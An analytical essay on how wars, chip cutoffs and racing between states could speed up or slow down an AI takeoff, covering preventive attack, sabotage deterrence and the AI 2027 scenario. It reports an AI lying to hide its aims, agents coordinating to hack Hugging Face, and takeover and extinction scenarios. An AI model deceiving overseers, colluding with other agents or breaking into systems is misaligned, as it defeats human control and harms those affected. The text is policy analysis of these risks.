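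The delay from a chip shortage also depends on how close AI is to taking over its own research. At recent rates, chips grow 3.3-fold a year and software efficiency grows threefold, which together raise effective compute about tenfold a year. If no new chips arrived and software kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would only triple each year, and what now takes a year would take about 25 months.

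A government could offset part of the loss by pooling the chips that companies already have. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. The new calculation in the table uses the middle of that range.

| Time until AI can do all AI research, without a war | With no new chips | With no new chips, but existing ones pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.1 years | 0.7 years |
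| 2 years | 4.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 4 years | 8.3 years | 7 years |

If full automation was four years away, the war would delay it by three years or more. If it was one year away, pooling would more than make up for the missing chips, and a war could bring the takeoff forward by about three months. The two effects would cancel out if full automation was about 15 months away.

The calculation probably underestimates the delay. It assumes that the government pools the chips at once, in the middle of a war and a financial crisis. It also assumes that software would keep improving at the same rate without larger machines, which Gundlach and colleagues' findings give some reason to doubt. However, some new chips would still arrive, which would shorten the delay. The claim that a war over Taiwan would delay advanced AI by years is therefore convincing if AI is still several years from doing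 its own research, but much weaker if Cotra is right about how close it is.

### Chips that keep running

Cutting off the chip supply does not affect chips already installed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated in January 2026 that companies had bought AI chips with the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The stock has grown much larger since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the chips Google makes with Broadcom, one part of the market, added the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

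The software feedback loop needs only chips that already exist. A successful blockade of Taiwan would come close to Eth and Davidson's thought experiment, in which the stock of hardware stops growing. If fully automated research can set off an intelligence explosion with constant compute, it can do so during a blockade. The millions of AI researchers that Chan and colleagues imagine at OpenAI would keep working.

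A chip cutoff would still rule out several kinds of explosion. AI could design better chips, but few factories could make them, so the chip-design loop would run very slowly. An explosion would also stall if it needed ever more compute for experiments (σ below 1), or if r rose above 1 only because hardware grew along with software. An explosion in software alone would remain possible, and that kind could also run fastest.

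A state could also move chips from other work to research. Epoch AI finds that the leading laboratories do not use much of the world's AI compute. Toews expects the price of chip access to rise steeply after a supply cutoff, which would favour large AI companies over start-ups even without a government order.

The United States would start with far more chips than China. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If nobody could buy new chips, that ratio of about seven to one would barely change. Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to chip supply shocks, and that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

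An amateur simulation, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, reaches the opposite conclusion. It models invasions in March and November 2026, neither of which happened, and in some versions the American lead shrinks to a few months. But it assumes that the leading Chinese project's computing power keeps growing about fivefold a year during the war, which is hard to reconcile with Huawei's low output. It also includes the theft of an American model. A chip cutoff would not prevent that, but China would still have far fewer chips to run the model on.

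### How long installed chips last

People who study the finances of AI companies disagree about how long the chips last. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), quotes a Google engineer who said that chips under normal AI workloads last one to two years, and three at most. SpaceDaily reported that Meta had found an annual failure rate of 9% while training its Llama model, and that Nvidia defended an estimate of four to six years. The software engineer Sean Goedecke cites evidence that chips last longer. He notes that Google says it has eight-year-old chips in constant use, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020.

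Companies usually replace chips before they break. Epoch AI found that developers typically stopped using a chip design to train the largest models about 3.9 years after its release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years for the five recent designs it studied. This measures how long a design stays competitive. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so a data centre with limited power can earn more by replacing its old ones. During a chip cutoff, operators would have no replacements and would keep their existing chips running until they failed.

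According to the growth equation, if 9% of the chips failed each year, as at Meta, software in Chan and colleagues' example would take about 19 months instead of 17 to reach the same level. The explosion would still happen as long as fewer than about 36% failed each year. If half failed each year, chips would be lost faster than better software could make up for them, and software would become only about 15 times better before progress died away.

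If the feedback loop is weak, a much smaller loss of chips would prevent an explosion. With r at 1.05 instead of 1.39, losing about 8% of them a year would be enough. Ordinary wear could then have the same effect as a treaty, but it would act much too slowly to interrupt a takeoff that was already well under way.

Most of the chips would also be fairly new. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. If every chip lasted exactly three years, that two thirds would keep working for at least two more years, longer than the 17 months in the example.

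### Data centres as targets

A chip cutoff would make every data centre more valuable. At the recent rate of growth, the world could replace a tenth of its AI computing power in about a month, so a missile that destroyed a large data centre in peacetime would cause an expensive delay. If a blockade of Taiwan stopped new chips from arriving, the loss would be permanent and the same strike would do lasting harm to a country's AI research.

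Computing power is also concentrated in fewer companies and larger sites. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Such sites need as much electricity as a city and would be hard to hide. Most American sites are much further from China than the Gulf data centres were from Iran, but distance would not protect them from cyberattacks or sabotage of their power supply.

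Spreading chips over many small sites would make them harder to destroy, but it would slow large training runs. It would not slow copies of a model that work separately. A state that feared attack might therefore do more research with the AI it already had and train fewer new models, which would lengthen the time between model generations. Whether states would attack each other's data centres to stop a takeoff is a separate question from the damage a war would do anyway.

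A fixed stock of chips could in principle make a takeoff easier to control. Governments would know roughly how many chips existed and where most of them were, and a country that shut its chips down could not secretly buy replacements. But the United States and China, the countries with the most chips, would be at war with each other, and they would have to agree to pause when they had the least reason to trust each other.

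### A general war

Bloomberg Economics assumes that a war over Taiwan would stay in the Asia-Pacific, with no attacks on the American or Chinese mainland and no nuclear weapons, though it warns that none of this is certain. In a general war those limits would not hold, and AI developers could no longer rely on the chips they had already installed.

Power would probably fail first. Even in peacetime, buyers wait several years for critical grid equipment, according to *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a study of chip companies. A country that lost hundreds of large transformers at once would wait longer, since the factories that make them would need power too. A nuclear explosion high above the ground could damage grids across a wide area without hitting any data centre. Some data centres have their own gas turbines, but these depend on pipelines, and governments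 would have to supply hospitals and water pumps before AI research.

War would also disrupt the networks, power, supplies and staff that data centres depend on. Broken cables would separate sites that had worked together. A training run would have to restart from its last saved copy each time it lost power. Cooling systems need water and spare parts, and the engineers who repair them might be dead, in the army or looking after their families. The leading American AI companies have many of their researchers in and around San Francisco, so a few attacks could remove much of the expertise needed to start again.

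Software would survive more easily than hardware. A finished model can be copied to any site with enough storage, and many open-weight models already exist on computers around the world. But models need chips to run. If a general war destroyed 99% of a country's AI chips just after AI had taken over the research, and the rest kept running, progress would take much longer to become ten times faster. In the example used earlier, the time would rise from 44 months to about 37 years with λ at 0.5, and from 23 months to about 190 years with λ at 1. Either would be a gradual takeoff, if a takeoff happened at all.

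A war late in a takeoff might not stop it. If software had already become a thousand times more efficient, the surviving 1% of chips could do ten times as much AI work as all the chips could at the start of the takeoff. A secure military site with its own power might then keep the takeoff going while the rest of the country collapsed. Few people would be able to supervise it, and the government that could have ordered it to stop might no longer exist. This combination of events is unlikely, but it would be an exception to Vinge's remark that a large nuclear war could be a "show stopper".

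The table compares each war with continued peacetime competition.

| War | Start of the takeoff | Speed once it begins | Ability to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional war, chip supply intact | Little change | Little change, unless the government pools chips or drops tests | Weaker, as governments suspend rules and armies come to depend on AI |
| War over Taiwan | Later, by years if full automation is still far off; possibly earlier if it is about a year away and the government pools chips | Slower if progress needs new hardware; about as fast if software alone is enough | Chips are easier to count, but the countries that own most of them are enemies |
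| General war between nuclear powers | Much later, or never | Very slow, unless the war comes late in the takeoff and a well-supplied site survives | Lack of power or chips would probably stop it; nobody might be able to stop a surviving site |

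## How the expectation of a hard takeoff could lead to war

A war could also begin because leaders expect a hard takeoff. A government that believes a rival will soon be far stronger may attack while it still has a chance of winning, even if the rival has done nothing hostile. Political scientists call this a preventive attack. If the attack failed, the rival might respond by rushing its AI research, which could help cause the hard takeoff that the attacker feared.

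### Fearon's commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In 1995 James Fearon explained why even rational governments may fail to reach such a settlement. One reason is the commitment problem, which Owen Cotton-Barratt illustrates in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* with a state that is about to build a superweapon. The state could promise never to use the weapon, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once the weapon was built.

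An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead to war. Two states dispute something worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. The winner of a war gets all of it, and each side loses 10 by fighting. At present each state has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 40 to each (half of 100, minus 10). An equal split would give each state 50, so both prefer it to war.

Now suppose that one state is about to build superintelligence, and that the other's chance of winning will be only 5% next year. By then 90 of the 100 will be left, and fighting will be worth

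0.05 × 90 − 10 = −5.5

to the declining state. It will no longer have any reason to fight, so the rising state will be able to take everything. The rising state can offer an equal split today, but both know that it will have no reason to honour the deal next year. The most it can actually hand over before then is this year's 10. The declining state compares that 10 with the 40 it can expect from fighting now, and attacks.

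A slower shift in power would make a deal possible. If the declining state's chance of winning a war took nine years to fall from 50% to 5%, the rising state could keep the peace by making a series of concessions over that time.

| Year | Declining state's chance of winning | Value of fighting that year | Payment that keeps the peace that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 45% | 30.5 | 8.5 |
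| 3 | 40% | 22 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 35% | 14.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 30% | 8 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 25% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 to 10 | 20% or less | Less than 0 | 0 |

The declining state receives 40 in total, as much as it could expect from war, and the rising state keeps 60 instead of 40. In this example, peace breaks down only if the declining state's chance of winning falls by more than about 5.6 percentage points in the first year. But this depends on military power rather than AI as such. If superintelligence arrived within months but new weapons still took years to build, power might shift slowly enough for a deal even after a hard takeoff.

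This example assumes that war does little damage. If each side lost more than 40 by fighting, the declining state would give up its share instead, and a nuclear war would do far more damage than that. A limited attack is more tempting. Suppose the declining state loses 5 by striking the rising state's data centres, and the strike keeps the odds even from then on, so that the two can settle on an equal split. The strike is then worth 45, compared with 10 for doing nothing. If the declining state counts a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000, the strike is worth the risk as long as the chance of escalation is below about 3%. If the strike works only half the time, the limit is about 1.5%. No government could estimate such small chances reliably, so two equally cautious governments might reach opposite decisions.

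### How a takeoff could upset the nuclear peace

Cotton-Barratt applies Fearon's theory to a period in which AI takes over scientific research. Today, states keep many promises because they will have to deal with each other again, and a state that starts a nuclear war can expect retaliation. A state that got far enough ahead, especially with weapons its rivals did not know about, might no longer have to fear retaliation. Its rivals could see this coming and conclude that they had to fight before it happened. Cotton-Barratt calls this "fundamental instability", because there is no peaceful arrangement that everyone has an interest in keeping.

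The leading state could also be the one to attack. If new technology favoured attackers so strongly that even a weaker country could do terrible harm, the leader might strike to stop a rival from developing it.

Cotton-Barratt also worries that leaders could fail to reach a peaceful arrangement even when one exists, which he calls "failure to navigate". They may hold out for more than they can get, or lack the time to build trust in an arrangement nobody has tried before. Secrets make this worse, because each government knows more about its own laboratories than about its rival's, and each has reasons to bluff. Faster research probably makes these secrets more numerous and more valuable. Some rulers might also gain personally from a war that harmed their country, for example if they expected AI to let them hold power without popular support.

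Cotton-Barratt does not estimate how likely such a war is. He is unsure whether war, misaligned AI or permanent totalitarian rule is the greatest danger from AI. His account of how a war could start is plausible, but it depends on a takeoff greatly shifting military power, or on leaders believing that it will.

Fearon himself doubts that it would shift that far. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he concludes that AGI would give a state little power to coerce a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival could answer any serious threat by raising the risk of nuclear war. In the example, the declining state could still make a war ruinous for the rising one, so its bargaining position would not collapse even though its chance of winning did. Fearon therefore sees less reason for extreme measures to stop another country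 from getting AGI first.

### Beliefs matter more than technology

A leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to dominate the world has the same motive to attack as one who is right. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND who wrote another chapter of the Perry World House volume, argues that expectations about AGI therefore matter more for peace than actual progress towards it. He adds that a motive leads to war only if deterrence also fails, meaning that leaders decide attacking is better than living with the alternative.

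Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI. States have also attacked, or considered attacking, rivals that were developing nuclear weapons. But the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not go to war to stop the Soviet Union from developing them. The US-Soviet case is closer to a race between two great powers, and war would be more destructive now that both sides have nuclear weapons.

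Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be much more likely if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, noting that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. China might not want to attack even then. Mueller suggests it could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal the results and put them to better use.

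Role-playing exercises give some idea of how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of them at RAND. Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to get it a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required the American government to bypass its usual procedures. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes another game, in which teams representing governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. The players had nothing to lose, so the games are poor evidence of how often real governments would attack. But they do show that people who expect AI to give the leader a decisive advantage can quickly come to consider an attack.

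This creates a dilemma for anyone who warns governments about AI, because leaders who don't believe in powerful AI may neglect safety, while leaders who do may consider a strike. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the factors that make preventive war more or less likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, a later version of their work suggests that the danger depends heavily on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military value of AGI, but he concedes that AI companies, which attract investors by promising enormous change, influence these beliefs more than the government does.

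### Deterrence by sabotage

States that cannot keep the peace through promises might do so through threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) proposed a system called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each state would make clear that it will disable any rival AI project that amounts to a bid for dominance, and a state that expects its project to fail has little reason to start it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the means as ranging from covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes, which the proposal treats as a last resort.

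MAIM directly addresses the commitment problem, because nobody has to trust a rising state that never gets far enough ahead to break its word. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to stop a rival from losing control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. Their proposal depends on the belief that superintelligence leads to world domination. Wildeford lists this belief first among MAIM's main claims in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, states would be running the risks of sabotage to prevent world domination that was unlikely to happen.

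The threat also has to be convincing enough that nobody needs to carry it out, whereas in Root's model both countries resort to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability depends on whether each side knows enough about the other's projects and is able enough to disrupt them. The two sides also need a shared understanding of what would provoke an attack, and they have to keep any attack from growing into a war.

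Detection may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals cannot observe each other's progress as reliably as the proposal requires. A satellite can spot a new data centre, but an intelligence explosion driven by software needs no new buildings. A company could switch chips from answering customers' questions to running automated AI researchers, and the site would look much the same from above. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could estimate the company's acceleration only within a wide range. Spies might obtain secrets that a company would not show an evaluator, but they would have to judge whether what they had stolen was complete.

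Timing matters as much as secrecy. Suppose a government needs six months to notice a rival's acceleration, confirm it and agree on a response. In Chan and colleagues' example, where research becomes ten times faster after 17 months, the government would have 11 months to spare. If the tripled compute cut those 17 months to 3.7, it would be more than two months too late. A government that expected to be too late could act earlier, on weaker evidence, and would then be more likely to attack a project that was never going to produce an explosion.

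There is also no obvious point at which to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for accelerated progress. Nine days later, Trump and Xi held a friendly meeting in Shenzhen, so neither government seems to have treated the announcement as an emergency. A state could keep making similar small advances, none alarming enough to start a war over, until its rivals could no longer stop it.

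Mazarr also questions whether the United States or China could carry out the threat, arguing that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's country without nuclear weapons. This objection is weaker than it looks, because computing power is concentrated in large sites, and destroying a few of them could disrupt the biggest training runs. But copies of an AI system that does research could keep working at smaller sites, so a limited attack might slow a software explosion without ending it.

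Cyberattacks would be less dangerous than missiles, but they may not remain possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would make the situation dangerously unstable. Better security against spies, which American laboratories need for other reasons, could therefore remove the milder options first. Mueller points out that a state that expects to escape blame for secret sabotage is hard to deter, so such attacks could become common even if both sides wanted to avoid a war.

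In an earlier commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluated MAIM's comparison with nuclear deterrence. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for signs of a breakthrough and prone to see one that was not there. Mazarr now argues that MAIM reverses Cold War logic, in which mutual destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first. MAIM relies instead on the constant threat of a first strike.

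### Surviving a rival's lead

A state could instead prepare to live with a rival that gets ahead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They want to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however AGI develops, and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

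In the bargaining example, such a strategy works by limiting how far a state's chance of winning falls. If the declining state could keep that chance at 45% next year instead of letting it fall to 5%, it would have no reason to fight now, even if it didn't trust its rival at all. A RAND paper from July 2026 adds the economic argument that countries that lose the race to develop advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they cope better with the accidents and disruption it causes.

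The weakness of the Rideout strategy is that a state has to prepare for weapons nobody has invented. Dispersed missile submarines, spare power lines and secure communications would help against many of them, but might not help against a superintelligence that found a vulnerability nobody had considered. Preparation also costs money now, slows AI companies down, and may achieve little if the enemy can attack whatever remains unprotected. However, most of these measures, such as hardening data centres, do not threaten anyone, so the strategy is less likely than MAIM to cause the war it is meant to prevent.

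Mazarr proposes combining resilience with restraint in what he calls a Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also gather intelligence on the other's progress and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. He admits that promises alone cannot solve the problem when the two countries trust each other so little. A promise not to attack a rival's AI has the same commitment problem as a promise not to exploit superintelligence, and the resilience is partly meant for cases where a promise fails.

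Cotton-Barratt suggests that states agree early on how to share the power AI brings as well as the wealth, because many leaders value power for its own sake. He hopes that trusted AI systems could one day inspect weapons or enforce treaties, but expects the danger to come first. In the Perry World House volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and close inspection would reveal secrets. They think the leading states and companies could more easily agree to keep military AI visibly separate from civilian AI. That separation would help both sides count weapons, but an intelligence explosion could still begin in a civilian laboratory.

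None of these strategies would necessarily slow a takeoff. Mazarr's could even speed it up, because two countries that each invest to avoid falling behind are in a race. He is less worried about this because he expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, at different times in different fields. If he is wrong and it arrives within weeks, promises and slow preparations would help much less, though measures already in place would still be useful.

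### From fear to takeoff

The expectation of a hard takeoff can bring one about only if leaders hold that expectation, it leads them to race or attack, and the race or attack speeds up AI research. Some of these steps are better supported than others.

The step from fear to a race has the best precedent, since fear of a German bomb helped start the Manhattan Project. It is less certain whether leaders today have a similar fear. Mazarr believes neither side yet expects a sudden strategic defeat, and he finds that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual.

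The theory that fear of a rival's future power can lead to war is sound and has some precedents, but none between two nuclear powers that could destroy each other. A deliberate, full-scale preventive war over AI therefore looks unlikely. Covert sabotage is much more plausible, because it is cheaper and leaders may think they can keep it limited.

The idea that war could speed up a takeoff is mostly conjecture. A successful attack on data centres or on Taiwan's chip factories would slow AI research, as intended. War would speed up the takeoff only if the attack did too little damage to stop the rival but frightened it into a crash programme. Suppose a strike destroys a tenth of a country's AI chips and its government responds by pooling the rest. If pooling had the effect in the middle of Berg and Ho's estimate, the largest project would have about four times as many chips as it had before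 the attack. Research would go twice as fast with λ at 0.5, and four times as fast with λ at 1. The attacker would have to destroy more than three quarters of the country's chips to cancel out the effect of pooling.

A nuclear war might produce the same reaction in a much poorer world. Cotton-Barratt expects the surviving powers to be more hostile and fearful, with stronger reasons to rush for powerful AI and less patience for caution. But they would have few working chips, so they could want a hard takeoff and be unable to bring one about.

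A gradual takeoff makes every step in this sequence less likely. Leaders have time to compare alarming forecasts with what AI does, a lead of a few months is worth less, and a rising state can make concessions before its rival becomes desperate. If someone does attack, other governments have time to step in before a crash programme gets far. Cotton-Barratt therefore favours a lasting slowdown of AI progress. He is more doubtful about temporary pauses, because progress could be more explosive afterwards, or some states could continue in secret.

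However, a gradual takeoff also gives rivals more years in which a war could start. If the chance of war were 1% a year, it would reach about 14% over 15 years, which is higher than the risk from a single year with a 10% chance. A slow transition is safer only if the yearly risk falls by a larger factor than the length of the transition grows, and this depends on whether governments use the extra time to reach agreements they can verify.

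## How a takeoff driven by a race or a war would differ from a gradual one

A takeoff driven by a race or a war would probably be fast, secret and hostile, but these features don't have to go together. The Cold War arms race was secret and hostile, but it lasted four decades. A hard takeoff could also be peaceful. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND paper on American strategy that includes the option of a consortium, including China, whose members would pool their computing power to build safe superintelligence. Pooling raises C in the growth model, so the consortium's takeoff could be faster than America's or China's alone.

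### A worked scenario

The best-known story of a hard takeoff driven by a race is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario about OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. The last column of the table shows how many times faster OpenBrain's algorithms improve with AI's help than without it.

| Date in the scenario | Event | Speed of algorithmic progress |
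|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain uses Agent-1 in its own research | 1.5 times |
| Mid-2026 | China begins merging its AI companies' research | – |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 times |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | – |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 surpasses the best human programmers | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10 times |
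| August 2027 | The White House asks for plans to attack Chinese data centres | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research | 50 times |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence arrives, if OpenBrain keeps racing | – |

Total progress speeds up less than algorithmic progress, because about half of total progress normally comes from additional compute, which keeps growing at its usual rate. In June, for example, algorithms improve ten times faster, but AI as a whole improves only about five times faster.

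According to the summary of AI 2027, researchers then discover that their AI has lied about research that could expose its real aims, and the news leaks. The story splits over whether OpenBrain continues at full speed or goes back to a weaker model. The evidence is frightening but speculative, and China is only a few months behind. The company leaders and defence officials who make the choice would also lose much of their power by slowing down.

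TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) recounts a "race" ending in which development continues and the AI eventually kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the government centralises computing power, brings in outsiders to supervise OpenBrain and has the company build AI whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain still builds a superintelligence, which answers to a committee of company leaders and officials.

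Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they chose the broad course of events they thought most likely, then added details that were each improbable. He recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals their AI develops. They also thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. That progress could therefore take between ten weeks and five years, a range that includes both hard and gradual takeoffs.

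Rivalry between states adds little to OpenBrain's speed. By August its research is moving 25 times faster, and the government has only drawn up a plan to give it other companies' data centres. Carrying out the plan would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, which in the growth model would make research 1.6 times faster with λ at 0.5 and 2.5 times faster with λ at 1. The race has more effect on whether anyone stops. American officials believe they have to continue or lose to China, and they ignore Chinese approaches about arms control.

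### Five differences

The table compares a gradual transition with a hard takeoff in which states race or fight.

| | Gradual transition | Hard takeoff driven by a race or a war | Main cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Years | Weeks or months | Speed |
| Leading actors | Several companies | Probably one project on each side | Speed and hostility |
| What outsiders can see | Products, papers and economic effects | Mostly buildings and power use | Secrecy |
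| Chances to correct mistakes | Many, between generations of AI | Few, and each one helps the rival | Speed and hostility |
| Who holds power afterwards | Possibly many groups | A few officials and executives, or the AI | Secrecy and hostility, with speed enlarging the lead |

Secrecy can leave the public with less warning than the speed of a takeoff alone would. In *AI 2027*, officials learn about Agent-2 ten months before superintelligence, but OpenBrain doesn't tell the public that it has AGI until five months before. The same amount of warning is also less useful in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues point out that cyberattacks and defences can both advance at the speed of AI, whereas a virus spreads by itself but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

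Speed also affects how many actors stay near the front. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models lag the best closed ones by four months. If progress were ten times faster than today, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Hostility between two governments can reduce the number further by leading each to merge its own companies, but it also makes them unlikely to merge their projects with each other. A race therefore probably leaves two leaders, while a peaceful joint project would leave one.

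Secrecy doesn't require an arms race. In the scenario, Britain's AI safety institute knows nothing about OpenBrain's best models because its agreement covers only models released outside the company. Chan and colleagues find a similar gap in real reporting rules, which either do not adequately cover AI used internally or do not specify what companies must report. Even honest disclosure is less useful when takeoff is fast. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, more than half of the four months between the first superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence in the scenario.

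Correcting a mistake takes time, and a race makes developers less willing to take it. In the scenario AI 2027, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so if OpenBrain paused it for a two-week investigation, the company would give up two years of progress at the old pace. In a peaceful takeoff the company could accept that loss. In a race its rival would gain ground during the pause, and in a war neither side could be sure that the other had paused. A slow race leaves more time for corrections, but the two sides may still refuse to use it.

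Developers have already had one serious mistake to learn from. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately coordinated and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but did little damage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). If he is right, even today's pace leaves little time between a warning and a disaster.

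Power could become concentrated even in a gradual transition. Chan and colleagues warn that a government that automates important work needs the cooperation of fewer people, which could happen over decades. A hard takeoff adds the danger that one project will get so far ahead that courts, companies and other states can no longer restrain it. The number of people who control that project depends more on secrecy and hostility than on speed. A fast takeoff under public supervision could therefore leave power more widely shared than a slow one inside two military programmes.

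### How the forecasts have changed

The scenario's writers have changed their forecasts several times. When they published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but thought AGI was more likely than not to come later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* explains that several newspapers later compared that most likely year with new median forecasts, which made the change look larger than it was.

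By July 2025, the AI 2027 team had pushed back their median forecast for a superhuman programmer by a year and a half. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later revised this figure to about 75%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the forecasts changed only slightly in August.

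Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision on 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times faster, which put it five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

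This revision depends heavily on METR's estimate, which outsiders can't fully check. The forecasters' other methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Their medians have moved by about a year and a half in each direction since the scenario appeared. The scenario's takeoff, from superhuman programmer to superintelligence, lasts only nine months, so a government that relied on such forecasts could prepare far too early or miss the takeoff altogether. Governments therefore also need current measurements from inside the companies.

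The scenario's political predictions have been less accurate than its technical ones. In it, China begins merging its companies' AI research in mid-2026, but Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba were still pursuing separate plans that year. AI research has therefore sped up without the state-run race the scenario describes. This suggests that commercial competition is enough to start the acceleration, but not that states would stay out of it later.

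### What role-playing can show

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, so the scenario and the exercises aren't independent evidence for each other. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments run war games about an intelligence explosion. They cite the *AI 2027* exercise, the game Intelligence Rising and a scenario about a surprise in cyberspace from RAND's Infinite Potential series.

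Even 25 games would be too few to rule out an unlikely outcome. If each game had an 11% chance of ending in war, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them did. This calculation assumes the games are independent, which is doubtful if the same organisers run them and the players have read the same scenarios.

A game's organisers usually decide how quickly AI improves, so the result can't show whether a real takeoff would be hard or gradual. Games are more useful for finding gaps in plans. When players in the RAND series recommended a response that the American government could not carry out under its usual procedures, they exposed a problem that officials could fix in advance.

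### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment, and that it would wait longer if necessary. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

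The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to its training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research. During the six weeks, its staff can improve their methods, test small models and train existing ones further, so the run that starts in January should begin with better methods than one started in November.

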